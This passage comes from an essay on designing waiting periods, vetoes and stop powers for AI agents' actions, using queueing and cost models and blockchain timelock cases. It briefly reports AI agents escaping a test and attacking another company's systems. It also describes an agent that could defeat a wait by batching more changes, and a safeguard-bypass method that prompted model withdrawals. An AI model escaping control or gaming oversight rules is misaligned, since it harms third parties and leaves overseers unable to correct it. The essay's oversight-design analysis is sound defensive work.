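and the average time from proposal to finished review is 1/(*m* − *a*) days. Suppose the team can review ten proposals a day and the hospital rounds its 31 hours up to a two-day window.

| Proposals a day | Average time to a finished review | Unreviewed after two days | Window that covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 2% | 1.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 14% | 3 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 37% | 6 days |
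| 9.9 | 10 days | 82% | 30 days |

When proposals rise from 8 to 9.5 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, the unreviewed share becomes about twenty times as large. This happens because the team's spare capacity falls from two reviews a day to half a review.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal duties into the software that runs AI agents, applies a similar model with several reviewers to human oversight. Under its test, review is too slow if the average wait is longer than the time in which the action can still be undone. That test seems too lenient, because in the hospital's queue, 37% of reviews finish too late when the average time to a finished review exactly equals the window.

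A short window requires a lot of spare capacity. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager's decision. The formula above implies that a single manager must be able to review 18 more orders an hour than arrive in order to decide 95% of them in time. Even if hardly any orders arrived, reviews would have to average about three minutes or less.

When *a* exceeds *m*, no fixed window is long enough. If 12 proposals arrive each day and the team can review ten, the backlog grows by two a day. After 30 days the backlog is 60, and a new proposal waits about six days; after 100 days, it waits 20. The hospital could keep the backlog from growing indefinitely by dropping proposals when their window closes, but at least one in six would still go unreviewed, however long the window was.

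A temporary surge is less serious. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for capping the load that AI output places on human reviewers, includes a guarantee that if arriving work never exceeds capacity by more than a fixed amount over any run of days, the backlog never grows by more than that amount. If the hospital's proposals never exceed the team's capacity by more than 15 over any run of days, a queue that starts empty will never exceed 15 proposals, or a day and a half of work. The guarantee holds even if proposals don't arrive at random, which is useful because an AI agent may well send them in batches.

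Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and type of risk. When the load exceeds this maximum, the organisation must add reviewers, pause low-priority agents or introduce delay. Delay lowers *a* only if it falls between one proposal and the next, as with the shocks to Beer's institutions.

Real review times may vary more than the simple model assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory in which the average wait before a review begins is proportional to (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. An exponential curve has C = 1. If a few of the hospital's proposals take most of a day to check and C rises to 2, the average wait at eight proposals a day rises from 0.4 days to 1 day, although the team is no busier on average. AI can increase this variability. In one of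 the paper's worked examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but tasks wait longer at low and moderate loads because errors that reviewers missed occasionally come back as long repair jobs.

Their model also casts doubt on treating *m* as fixed. When a queue is long, each minute spent on one draft holds up all the others, so reviewers who want to minimise total cost should check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. In one calculation, a rise in the number of risky drafts raised the risk level below which drafts go unchecked from about 11% to 33%. A hospital's queue might therefore be moving well because the team has stopped reading carefully. Planted errors would expose this, and Reid and colleagues would track the share that reviewers catch alongside queue length and time per approval.

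### Step 3: weigh the harm against the cost of waiting

Covering 95% of reviews may be too little for a change that could poison patients and too much for one that rewords a reminder. To take the stakes into account, let

- *c* be the cost of each day's delay,
- *p* the probability that a proposal is harmful,
- *H* the cost of the harm if a harmful proposal takes effect, and
- *r* the daily rate at which the team finds and cancels harmful proposals, so that a share e^(−rW) of them remains after W days.

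The expected cost of a wait of W days is then

cW + pH·e^(−rW)

The first term is the cost of waiting and the second is the expected harm that remains. Waiting longer costs *c* a day and reduces the expected harm at a rate of pHr·e^(−rW) a day, which gets smaller as the easy catches run out. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

W* = (1/r) ln(pHr/c)

If pHr is less than *c*, waiting costs more than it saves from the very start, and the best wait is zero.

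Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is 1 per day and *c* is $2,000 a day. For a change to chemotherapy doses that could do $10 million of harm, W* = ln(50), or about 3.9 days. The expected cost, counting both delay and remaining harm, is then about $9,800, compared with $100,000 if the change took effect at once. A change that could do at most $100,000 of harm should take effect at once, because its expected harm is only $1,000, which is less than the cost of one day's delay. With these values, a delay is worthwhile only if the possible harm exceeds $200,000.

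The formula is much older than AI agents. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes the version that Goel and Okumoto published around 1980 for deciding when to stop testing software and release it. There, *p* is the expected number of faults, *H* is the extra cost of repairing a fault after release, and *c* is the daily cost of testing. This version also gives a testing time of zero if testing costs more than it saves. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the same expression for how long a reviewer should spend on one AI draft.

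The queue from the previous step supplies a value for *r*. If the team cancels every harmful proposal it reviews, a harmful proposal survives for W days only if its review hasn't finished by then, so *r* is simply *m* − *a*. The best wait therefore depends on both the stakes and the workload:

| Possible harm | 8 proposals a day (r = 2) | 9 a day (r = 1) | 9.5 a day (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
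| $1 million | 1.2 days | 1.6 days | 1.8 days |
| $10 million | 2.3 days | 3.9 days | 6.4 days |

Because of the logarithm, errors in *p* and *H* change the result fairly little, which helps because nobody knows either value well. When *r* is 1, a tenfold error in either one changes the wait by 2.3 days.

Errors in *r* matter more. For the $10 million change, the best wait is 3.9 days if *r* is 1 and about 16 days if *r* is 0.1. The wait peaks at about 18 days when *r* is roughly 0.05, then falls quickly as *r* decreases further, and is zero once *r* is 0.02 or less. When *r* is 0.02, a harmful change would take an average of 50 days to find, and waiting to discover it would cost more than the harm prevented. The hospital would have to find faults faster or decide whether the change was worth making.

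*r* may be very low for rules like these. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes defects in hospitals' automated advice as surprisingly common, and notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, which found that hospitals' testing and monitoring were inadequate to catch such malfunctions before they reached users. If the agent's change would silently remove an allergy warning, holding it for four days achieves nothing unless somebody enters a test patient with that allergy and checks whether the warning appears.

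Some faults may escape any review. Bartolucci and Vivo include a share of such errors, and the same adjustment works here. If half of the harmful proposals have such faults, only the other half justify waiting, and the best wait for the $10 million change falls from 3.9 days to 3.2. Another $50,000 of expected harm remains however long the hospital waits. The hospital can reduce this harm only in other ways, such as trying the change on one ward first.

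The formula also assumes that each day of delay does the same harm and that the team can cancel any action it finds to be wrong. But the harm can rise suddenly, for instance when a drug shortage begins. On cancelling, *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* argues that pharmacists who oversee AI-generated decisions need the authority to restrict or halt a function.

The harm caused by a delay includes any harm the existing rule does in the meantime. If the old dose limit is dangerous, patients remain exposed to it throughout the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI companies should advance, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of danger. *State hazard* builds up while a model of a given capability is in use, and *step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger one. Going slower adds months of state hazard and leaves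 step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the time to develop protection. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, which plays the same role in the model as *r* does in the hospital's formula.

The formula also requires measuring patients' lives and the cost of delay in the same units, which is difficult. People who reject this comparison can skip the formula and set a maximum acceptable chance of harm instead. If the hospital accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a change is harmful and gets through, and *p* is 1%, then e^(−rW) must be at most 1%. With *r* at 1, that takes 4.6 days, regardless of what each day of delay costs.

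### Step 4: check whether the problem grows while people respond

The harm considered so far is a fixed amount that either happens or doesn't. Other problems grow, so a late correction has more to fix. Suppose the agent bases each new default dose on what doctors have recently ordered. Doctors tend to accept the default, so if doses drift above the intended level, the agent treats the higher doses as normal and proposes even higher ones.

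Let *x* be the gap between actual and intended doses, and *g* the rate at which it grows if nobody intervenes. The team reads reports and pushes doses back in proportion to the gap it sees, with strength *k*. Its information and its response together take *T* days, so the correction today depends on the gap *T* days ago:

dx/dt = g·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The strength *k* has to be greater than *g*, because otherwise the correction couldn't cancel the growth even if there were no delay.

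Suppose first that a team corrects gently, with *k* barely above *g*, while the gap drifts wider at a steady speed *v*. The team's figure for the gap is *T* days old, so it is too low by *vT*, and the correction falls short by *kvT*, or roughly *gT* times *v*. The drift dies away if *gT* is below 1, because the shortfall is then smaller than the drift that caused it, and speeds up if *gT* is above 1.

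A stronger correction would stop that drift, but it causes overshooting, for the same reason that insulin doses stack. The team keeps cutting doses until the first cut shows up in its figures. By then doses are too low, and the same thing happens in the other direction. On the borderline between swings that fade and swings that grow, *x* oscillates at a constant size with some frequency ω. Putting x = cos(ωt) into the equation gives two conditions:

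k·cos(ωT) = g and k·sin(ωT) = ω

Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives gT = ωT/tan(ωT). The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is always larger than the angle itself, so the right-hand side is always below 1. However strong the correction, then, its swings start to grow at some delay shorter than 1/g. Gentle corrections can tolerate delays close to 1/g, and no correction of this kind can tolerate more. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove this limit and give the longest tolerable delay for each strength:

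T = arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²)

The same expression follows from a more general one for equations of this type. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) uses the general expression to determine where these equations are stable.

If the gap grows by 10% a day (*g* = 0.1), the limit is ten days, or about 1.4 times the seven days in which the gap doubles. These are the delays the team could tolerate:

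| Strength of correction, k (per day) | Longest delay before the swings grow |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 9.4 days |
| 0.2 | 6.0 days |
| 0.5 | 2.8 days |
| 1 | 1.5 days |

A team that responds late is therefore safer if it corrects gently, which is hard to do when doses are visibly wrong.

Badly placed waiting periods can cause this problem. Suppose the team corrects with strength 0.2 and a total delay of five days, which is stable. If the hospital then makes every rule change wait two days, including the team's own corrections, the delay becomes seven days and the swings grow. The waiting period should apply to the agent's changes but not to corrections, as in the asymmetric rules described earlier.

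Kunisch and Rodrigues avoid the limit by basing the correction on a prediction of where the process will be when the correction takes effect. The prediction accounts for corrections already on their way, much as an insulin pump accounts for insulin that has yet to act. This requires a good model of the process, which a hospital might have for doses but nobody has for the effect of AI on employment, for example. A simpler option is to stop the agent altogether, which brings *g* down to zero or close to it and avoids the limit, because the limit applies to corrections that are proportional to the problem.

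Waiting can also reduce *g* itself. Suppose the agent works in cycles of length *L*, and the gap is multiplied by a factor *M* in each cycle. The growth rate is then ln(M)/L. If the hospital adds a wait *w* to every cycle, the rate becomes ln(M)/(L + w), so it is lower by the factor

L/(L + w)

If the gap grows by 65% in each five-day cycle, its growth rate is about 0.1 a day. Adding a five-day wait to every cycle halves that rate to 0.05 and doubles the longest delay at which any correction can still work, from 10 days to 20.

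That holds only if work stops during the wait. If the agent spends the five days preparing the next round of changes, that round is ready as soon as the wait ends, and the gap grows as fast as it did before. If only a share *s* of the waiting time goes into useful preparation, the factor is L/(L + (1 − s)w), as long as the preparation doesn't finish the next round early. If the agent uses 80% of the wait, growth falls by a sixth instead of a half. The agent could also put twice as many changes into each round, which would cancel the benefit without breaking the rule. Whether work stops during the wait also matters for rules that would hold new AI models back from AI research, one of the policies in Gan's model.

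### Step 5: revise the wait as evidence arrives

The hospital has to choose its first waiting period before it has good figures for *p* or *r*. Waiting can produce better figures, a benefit that the cost formula leaves out.

Economists worked out the value of such a wait in the 1970s, while studying whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that an irreversible decision with uncertain benefits can be worth postponing even if it looks profitable on average and the delay costs money. Someone who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but someone who builds on it now can't make it wild again.

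Suppose the agent proposes to merge the drug-ordering rules of two hospitals into a single set, which staff could not practicably separate later. There is a 70% chance that the merger saves $300,000 and a 30% chance that it costs $500,000 in errors and confusion. On average it gains $60,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead. But suppose a one-month test would reveal whether the merger would save or lose money, and that a month's delay would reduce the savings by $30,000. If the hospitals test first, they merge only if the test shows a saving, and gain 70% of $270,000, which is $189,000 on average. Waiting a month is therefore worth $129,000 more than merging now.

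If the hospital learned nothing from the test, it would merge a month later and gain $39,000 on average, less than it would gain by merging immediately. The difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, here $150,000, is the *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The $129,000 also takes account of the cost of the delay, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether to wait. Economists use the name "option value" for both quantities, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they relate.

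The case for waiting is strongest for all-or-nothing choices like this merger. When people choose how much to do, such as how many wards should get a new rule, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favour doing less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it favours doing less in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later.

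So far, the hospital has learned by waiting. It could also learn by trying the new rules on two wards, which would reveal problems that a test on paper would miss but would expose some patients to them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a government should regulate a company when both kinds of learning are possible.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale it up and can never scale it back down. The company and the government both learn about it as it spreads and as time passes, and the company knows at least as much as the government. The company is also more willing to take risks than society would like, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. The government could tax the technology, cap it or combine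 the two in complicated ways.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* offers the best worst-case guarantee. To set the limit, the government works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go further than that in any period, and charges it nothing for staying below the limit. Each period's limit depends on what the government has learned by then, so it may rise quickly after good news and stop rising after bad news.

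The proof starts with the worst case, in which the company knows nothing that the government doesn't, so no policy can do better than the government's own preferred path. In every other case, the company either goes as fast as the limit allows, which is what the government would have done, or goes slower, probably because it knows something discouraging or wants to wait for more information. Since the company is less cautious than society, any danger serious enough to slow the company down is serious enough for society to want the slowdown too. Society therefore does at least as well as it would under the government's preferred path.

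A government might threaten a heavy tax next year but prefer not to impose it when the time comes. If companies expect this, the threat won't affect them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and leaves the government with no reason to switch to a better one later. They add that the results still hold if the extra time lets people reduce the technology's dangers, for instance through safety research.

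This supports a limit that changes with the evidence more strongly than it supports any fixed wait. For the hospital, that would mean allowing the new rules on two wards at first, then on six if errors stay low, and on all 24 only when the results justify it. With a fixed one-month wait, the staff would learn less before the rules took effect across the whole hospital at once.

But the results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model assumes that a company always does worse when the technology turns out badly, even if it suffers less than everyone else. An agent or company that gained from the harm might go slower for reasons unrelated to society's interests, and the argument about slower companies would no longer apply. The guarantee also covers only the worst case. A government that knew much of what the company knew might do better on average with another policy. And to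 work out its preferred path, the government still has to estimate the odds and the stakes, with numbers like the hospital's *p* and *H*. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

The hospital can at least update its own estimates. Suppose that in six months the agent makes 1,440 proposals and the team finds five harmful ones. That suggests that *p* is about 0.35% rather than 1%, and the best wait for a $10 million change falls from 3.9 days to 2.9. But the team may have missed some. If it caught 60% of the errors that the hospital planted as a test, there were probably about eight harmful proposals, and the wait should be nearer 3.4 days.

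## Writing the rule: notice, veto and what happens when time runs out

A hospital that has calculated a wait of 31 hours still has to turn the number into a rule. The 31 hours could begin when the agent submits a change, when the message reaches a pharmacist's inbox, or when the pharmacist opens it, and over a weekend those moments may be two days apart. A workable rule settles that and six other points. For the hospital's drug-ordering agent, the answers might look like this:

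| What the rule must fix | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Start of the clock | When a complete notice reaches the pharmacist on duty |
| Notice | The exact change, a plain description that the agent did not write, and the deadline |
| Veto | Any one member of the review team |
| Edited proposals | Any edit starts a new 31 hours |
| Default on expiry | Changes to chemotherapy doses lapse; reworded reminders take effect |
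| Fast path | The chief pharmacist, and only to restore an earlier version |
| Log | Times of notice, opening, decision and execution; every use of the fast path; every change to the rule |

When the clock should start depends on what happens to unanswered proposals when time runs out. If they take effect, anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny can submit them just before a weekend, so the clock should start only when the notice reaches someone on duty. If unanswered proposals lapse, a reviewer can block one by never opening it, so the clock shouldn't depend on opening.

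European consumer law gives sellers a reason to notify buyers of their right to withdraw. A buyer has 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and up to 12 months more if the seller fails to give this notice.

### A timelock, step by step

People who write such rules for blockchains have to settle every point exactly, because software applies the rule as written. Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its COMP token vote on changes to its code, and a program called a *timelock* holds each approved change for a fixed time. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm, audited the update that introduced the timelock and described a minimum of two days in the queue. The code, in a copy that ryanmmmmm (2021) posted as *timelock*, sets a minimum delay of 2 days, a maximum of 30, and a grace period of 14. It works as follows:

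1. **Queue.** Compound's voting program submits the exact instruction: which program to call, which function, with what inputs and how much money, and the earliest time it may run. That time must be at least the current delay away. The timelock combines these details into a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, and stores it. It also publishes the details.
2. **Wait.** The timelock refuses to run the instruction before the stated time.
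3. **Execute or cancel.** To run the instruction, the voting program supplies the same details again. The timelock recalculates the hash, confirms that it is in the queue and that the time has come, and carries out the instruction. Cancelling removes the hash from the queue.
4. **Expire.** If nobody runs the instruction within 14 days of its earliest time, the timelock treats it as stale and will never run it.

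The expiry stops people from holding an approved change and using it a year later, when conditions are different. Any edit to a proposal changes its hash, so if someone changes one digit of an approved payment, the new version is not in the queue and has to wait from the beginning.

Only the timelock can change its own delay, so a proposal to shorten the delay must first wait out the current one. Otherwise an attacker could shorten the delay first and then do the damage. A company that delays its AI agent's actions needs the same protection for the delay setting, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

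According to Compound's documentation, a proposal goes through two days of review, three days of voting and finally two days in the timelock, so the process takes at least a week. After the vote, the proposer can still cancel the proposal. Anyone else can cancel it only if the proposer's voting power has fallen below the amount needed to propose. A user who spots a fault on the last day therefore usually can't veto the proposal.

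Users can leave during the delay. In *Compound V2 Proposal Execution and Timelock*, cursedid0l gives the example of a lender who dislikes a new way of setting interest rates and withdraws their money before it takes effect. OpenZeppelin says its timelock gives users time either to leave or to persuade someone who can cancel. But for most AI actions, the delay needs to come with a veto, because the people affected can't leave. Patients can't withdraw from a hospital's dosing rules, and PocketOS's customers couldn't have withdrawn their bookings from a database they had never heard of.

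Compound's voters later considered a stronger veto. A proposal on Tally, a website for such votes, described a guardian who could cancel any proposal. This power would end after six months unless voters renewed it. A later proposal set the expiry at 12 September 2026.

Publishing a proposal doesn't ensure that people can understand it. ChainSecurity, another security firm, showed that the voting website displayed part of one Compound proposal as a long block of unreadable data. The firm wrote a free tool that translates such data into named functions and inputs. An AI agent's proposal may be just as hard to read if the notice contains only the raw command.

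### Seven days to disprove a claim

Optimistic rollups, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, use a delay without a vote. A *rollup* handles transactions outside Ethereum to make them cheaper, then reports the resulting balances to Ethereum. It is "optimistic" because Ethereum doesn't redo the calculation. The reported balances stand unless someone proves them wrong during a *challenge period* of about seven days. People who withdraw money through the rollup's own system have to wait until that period ends.

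Compound needs at least 400,000 votes to approve a change, but one challenger with a valid proof can defeat a false report, however many people support it. This works because a computer can check the disputed calculation. The same method would suit AI proposals whose faults software can prove, such as a payment that exceeds a limit or a command that would delete a live database. It wouldn't suit a proposed drug dose, because software can't prove that a dose is unwise.

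Checking the balances takes less than a week, but designers chose seven days mainly to allow for an attack in which the people who add transactions to Ethereum refuse to include the challenger's messages. A dispute can take many messages, since the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation. Blocking them for a week would be expensive and conspicuous, and it would give Ethereum's users time to notice and organise a response, such as refusing to accept the attackers' blocks. Seven days is a rough judgement of how quickly a large, loosely organised community could respond, and developers still argue about it.

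The wait ties up people's money, but many avoid it by using other firms. These firms check the balances themselves, pay the user within minutes for a small fee, and collect the original money a week later. A company could let a trusted insurer speed up an AI agent's payment on similar terms, if the insurer checked the payment and agreed to bear any loss.

Optimism is also an example of a delay that did not provide its intended protection. From late 2021 until June 2024, users waited a week to withdraw, but the public had no working way to prove a report false. Users relied on a small group of people connected with the project to intervene.

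### What silence should mean

In a rollup, silence means that the report stands. For a proposal from an AI agent, the better default depends on which mistake costs more. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered proposal is harmful, *H* the harm it would do, and *B* the cost of letting a harmless proposal lapse. If silence approves, the average cost is *pH*. If silence cancels, it is (1 − *p*)*B*. Cancelling is therefore better when

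pH > (1 − p)B

With *p* at 1%, a proposal should lapse if its possible harm is more than 99 times the cost of losing it. Suppose a lapsed reminder costs $50 of staff time to resubmit, and a badly worded one could do $1,000 of harm. The reminder should take effect, because $1,000 is less than 99 times $50, which is $4,950. If a lapsed chemotherapy change costs $2,000 and a wrong one could do $10 million of harm, the change should lapse, because the harm is above the threshold of $198,000.

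Cancelling unanswered proposals by default gives whoever wants the change a reason to find the reviewer and get an answer, while approving them by default gives that person a reason to keep quiet. A third option is to pass unanswered proposals to a second reviewer with a new deadline, which helps when the first is ill but adds work when the whole team is busy.

### Compound, 2021: the repair had to wait too

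On 29 September 2021, Compound carried out Proposal 62, which changed how it paid COMP tokens as rewards to lenders and borrowers. A bug in the update let some users claim far more than they were due. By that evening, they had claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Robert Leshner, who founded the company that first built Compound, put the worst case at 280,000 tokens. He said that nobody had a control to switch off the rewards and that any change needed the seven-day process.

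A volunteer wrote and submitted a temporary fix, Proposal 63, within hours, but it couldn't take effect for a week. More tokens kept flowing from a reserve into the faulty program, which raised the number at risk to about 480,000. Tally's newsletter put the possible loss at up to $140 million.

Proposal 63 would have stopped the rewards by making every claim fail, which would also have broken other services that claimed rewards automatically for their customers. Voters approved it by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October in favour of a better repair. That repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). By 14 October, users had returned 163,000 tokens, another 130,000 had never left the program, and about 200,000 were still missing, worth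 about $60 million at roughly $300 each.

Compound did have a fast path. Its Pause Guardian, a group chosen by token-holders, could immediately switch off four functions, including borrowing. It could not switch them back on or stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans. This was a careful version of the asymmetric rule described earlier, but the four functions did not include claiming rewards. Anyone who writes a list of emergency stops should expect the emergency to involve something that is not on it, and should test the list against faults that nobody has seen yet.

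The wait had also failed to keep the bug from taking effect. Proposal 62 had gone through the full process, several people had checked it, and it passed by 729,781 votes to nil. People had seven days to catch the bug but no better means of finding it. Afterwards, Compound's users discussed more thorough testing and a way to reverse a flawed update. A company could build on the second idea by including in each proposal its own reversal, which people would approve along with the change. If the change went wrong, staff could restore the old version at once. That power should end after a few weeks, so that nobody can use it to undo a security repair a year later.

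### Beanstalk, 2022: a day's warning that nobody used

Beanstalk was a blockchain project that issued a coin meant to stay at one dollar. Its users voted on changes, with voting power based on how much they had deposited. Most changes had to wait until voting closed, but an emergency function could carry out a change after 24 hours if two thirds of the vote supported it.

On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to the Beanstalk project. Number 18 would send the project's funds to the attacker, and number 19 would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. According to Rekt's *Beanstalk*, the attacker named number 19 "Bip18", short for Beanstalk Improvement Proposal 18, which labelled the donation as the harmful proposal. *Regulatory capture*, from the newsletter Flipside Governance, adds that one of the proposals referred to an address that contained no code yet. If so, there was nothing at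 that address to inspect during the wait.

The developers had seen the attacker's two proposals, although Halborn's *Explained* concludes that the attack apparently went unnoticed. At a public meeting Beanstalk held after the theft, the developers recalled thinking it strange that these were the first proposals their team hadn't known about in advance. But both appeared to be the same donation to Ukraine, so they "didn't think much of it". They had the power to pause the whole system but didn't use it.

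At about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, a little over 24 hours after the proposals went in, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion, which needed no collateral because the borrower has to repay such a loan within the same transaction. The attacker deposited the money, which gave them more than three quarters of the vote, and called the emergency function. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the function checked that the proposal was open, had not already run, was at least 24 hours old and had two thirds of the vote, and that voting had not ended. The proposal met all these conditions, so the program transferred the funds, and the attacker repaid the loan and kept the rest, all in one transaction.

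The thief took about $77 million of users' money, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The $182 million reported in Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) also includes the project's own coins, which lost most of their value. The developers paused the system and switched off voting only after the theft.

During the 24-hour wait, the proposal had almost no support and looked as if it would fail. The sudden majority that should have caused alarm came after the wait, when nobody had time to respond. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, blames the lack of any delay between the vote and its execution. GoodDollar's *CompoundVotingMachine* describes a voting program that postpones execution if the result changes late, so that at least 24 hours remain. Compound instead records everyone's voting power before voting begins, so a loan taken out later adds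 no votes.

The emergency function allowed a shorter wait if a larger majority approved. Tally's newsletter had mentioned the same arrangement six months earlier as a possible remedy for Compound. A larger majority is good protection only if an attacker can't obtain votes cheaply. Similarly, a rule that lets an AI agent act early if three AI reviewers agree isn't good protection if the reviewers are copies of one model, since they may all make the same mistake.

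A safer fast path would restrict what people can do with it. The one in the hospital's rule can only restore an earlier version, and Compound's Pause Guardian could only switch things off. Beanstalk's could do anything, including give away all the money. Chainscore Labs' *How to Architect a Timelock for AI Model Deployments*, a guide for engineers, suggests other limits for updates to AI models. An emergency change would need public evidence of a failure and the agreement of at least five of nine trusted people, and it would still wait one hour. The guide reports no trial of this design, and Compound could have lost a great deal in an hour. But the delay would have given Beanstalk's developers an hour to pause the system after seeing the sudden majority.

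### How often people use the time

For decades, consumer law has given buyers time to change their minds. In the United States, someone who buys from a door-to-door seller usually has three business days to cancel. For a 2014 article, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses that have to offer such rights. The businesses reported that customers rarely cancelled. Those that told customers about the right aloud as well as in writing reported more cancellations than those that gave only written notice.

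The survey depends on what businesses remembered and chose to report, and few cancellations may mean that most buyers were happy. Buyers are also reconsidering their own decisions, which people are reluctant to reverse, whereas someone reviewing an AI agent's proposal is judging the agent's decision. Even so, the difference between spoken and written notice suggests that a message in a queue is a weak warning. A phone call would be better for the few proposals that could do serious harm.

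Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. But Ghanem argues that a steady stream of mostly correct requests, like this one, makes reviewers careless.

Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. This can work well for code that can be restored, but not for a single command like the one at PocketOS.

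People sometimes see a danger and have a simple way to stop it, but still do nothing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a marked stop button that anyone was allowed to press. He died ten days later. Such cases are rare, but this one shows why a rule should make a named person responsible for responding. At Beanstalk, too, nobody was responsible for checking the proposals, although everyone could see them.

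### Who may stop a running AI system

A veto works before an action begins. Once an AI system is running, someone needs the legal power to stop it, and Perez finds that the law rarely grants that power. Of 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again.

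No American law or order written specifically for AI gives an agency the power to halt a system in operation, but the government has halted two by using export controls. On 12 June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis, so Anthropic had little to challenge and other companies couldn't tell what might lead to another order.

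The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. A company that uses such a system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system poses certain risks. The Union has postponed both duties until at least December 2027. Perez objects that the law does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume. South Korea's law provides for an "emergency shutdown", but only when an agency requests it.

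In practice, the power to stop an AI system usually belongs to whoever runs it or owns the computers involved, so each party may have only part of that power. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion into its own systems, but it didn't know where the agents came from and had no control over them. OpenAI had control of the agents but took four days to discover that they were its own.

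Perez also had two language models from different companies classify reports of harm in the AI Incident Database. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone might have, people dealing with deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly had some means to intervene but no clear authority, while those dealing with robots, vehicles and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI systems, because a system that is stopped before it does harm is unlikely to appear in a database of harms.

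Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain ways to stop an AI agent at several points, such as its login credentials and the computers it runs on, and giving governments an emergency power over the infrastructure. A waiting period makes part of this easier, because cancelling a queued command avoids the damage that halting a running system can do. A company can give its staff a veto over its own agents without a new law, but it needs a contract or the law to give them one over another company's agents.

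### A test for an auditor

An auditor can use four measurements to tell whether a waiting period works. Suppose that, over three months, a company holds 1,000 proposals from its AI agents and plants another 30 with deliberate faults.

| Measurement | Result | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rate | 7 of 1,000 real proposals | None for months |
| Opened before expiry | 700 of 1,000 | A falling share, or many opened for only a few seconds |
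| Use of the fast path | 30 actions | Frequent use, or few genuine emergencies on later review |
| Planted proposals vetoed | 12 of 30 | Serious faults that nobody catches |

The veto rate is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of zero may mean that nobody is reading the proposals, that the agents propose nothing harmful, or that developers fixed the agents' worst behavior because they knew someone would look. An auditor should therefore ask for the reasons behind the seven vetoes. If all seven concerned spelling mistakes, the company got very little from three months of delay.

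The share of proposals that someone opened shows how far to trust the veto rate. Here, nobody opened 300 of the proposals, and all 300 took effect under a rule that approves by default. The auditor should take these figures from the log, not from the reviewers' account, and should check that neither the agent nor the reviewers can edit the log.

The auditor should read each case that used the fast path and decide whether waiting would have done more harm than acting immediately. If 25 of 30 uses came in the last week of the quarter, staff were probably using the fast path to meet deadlines.

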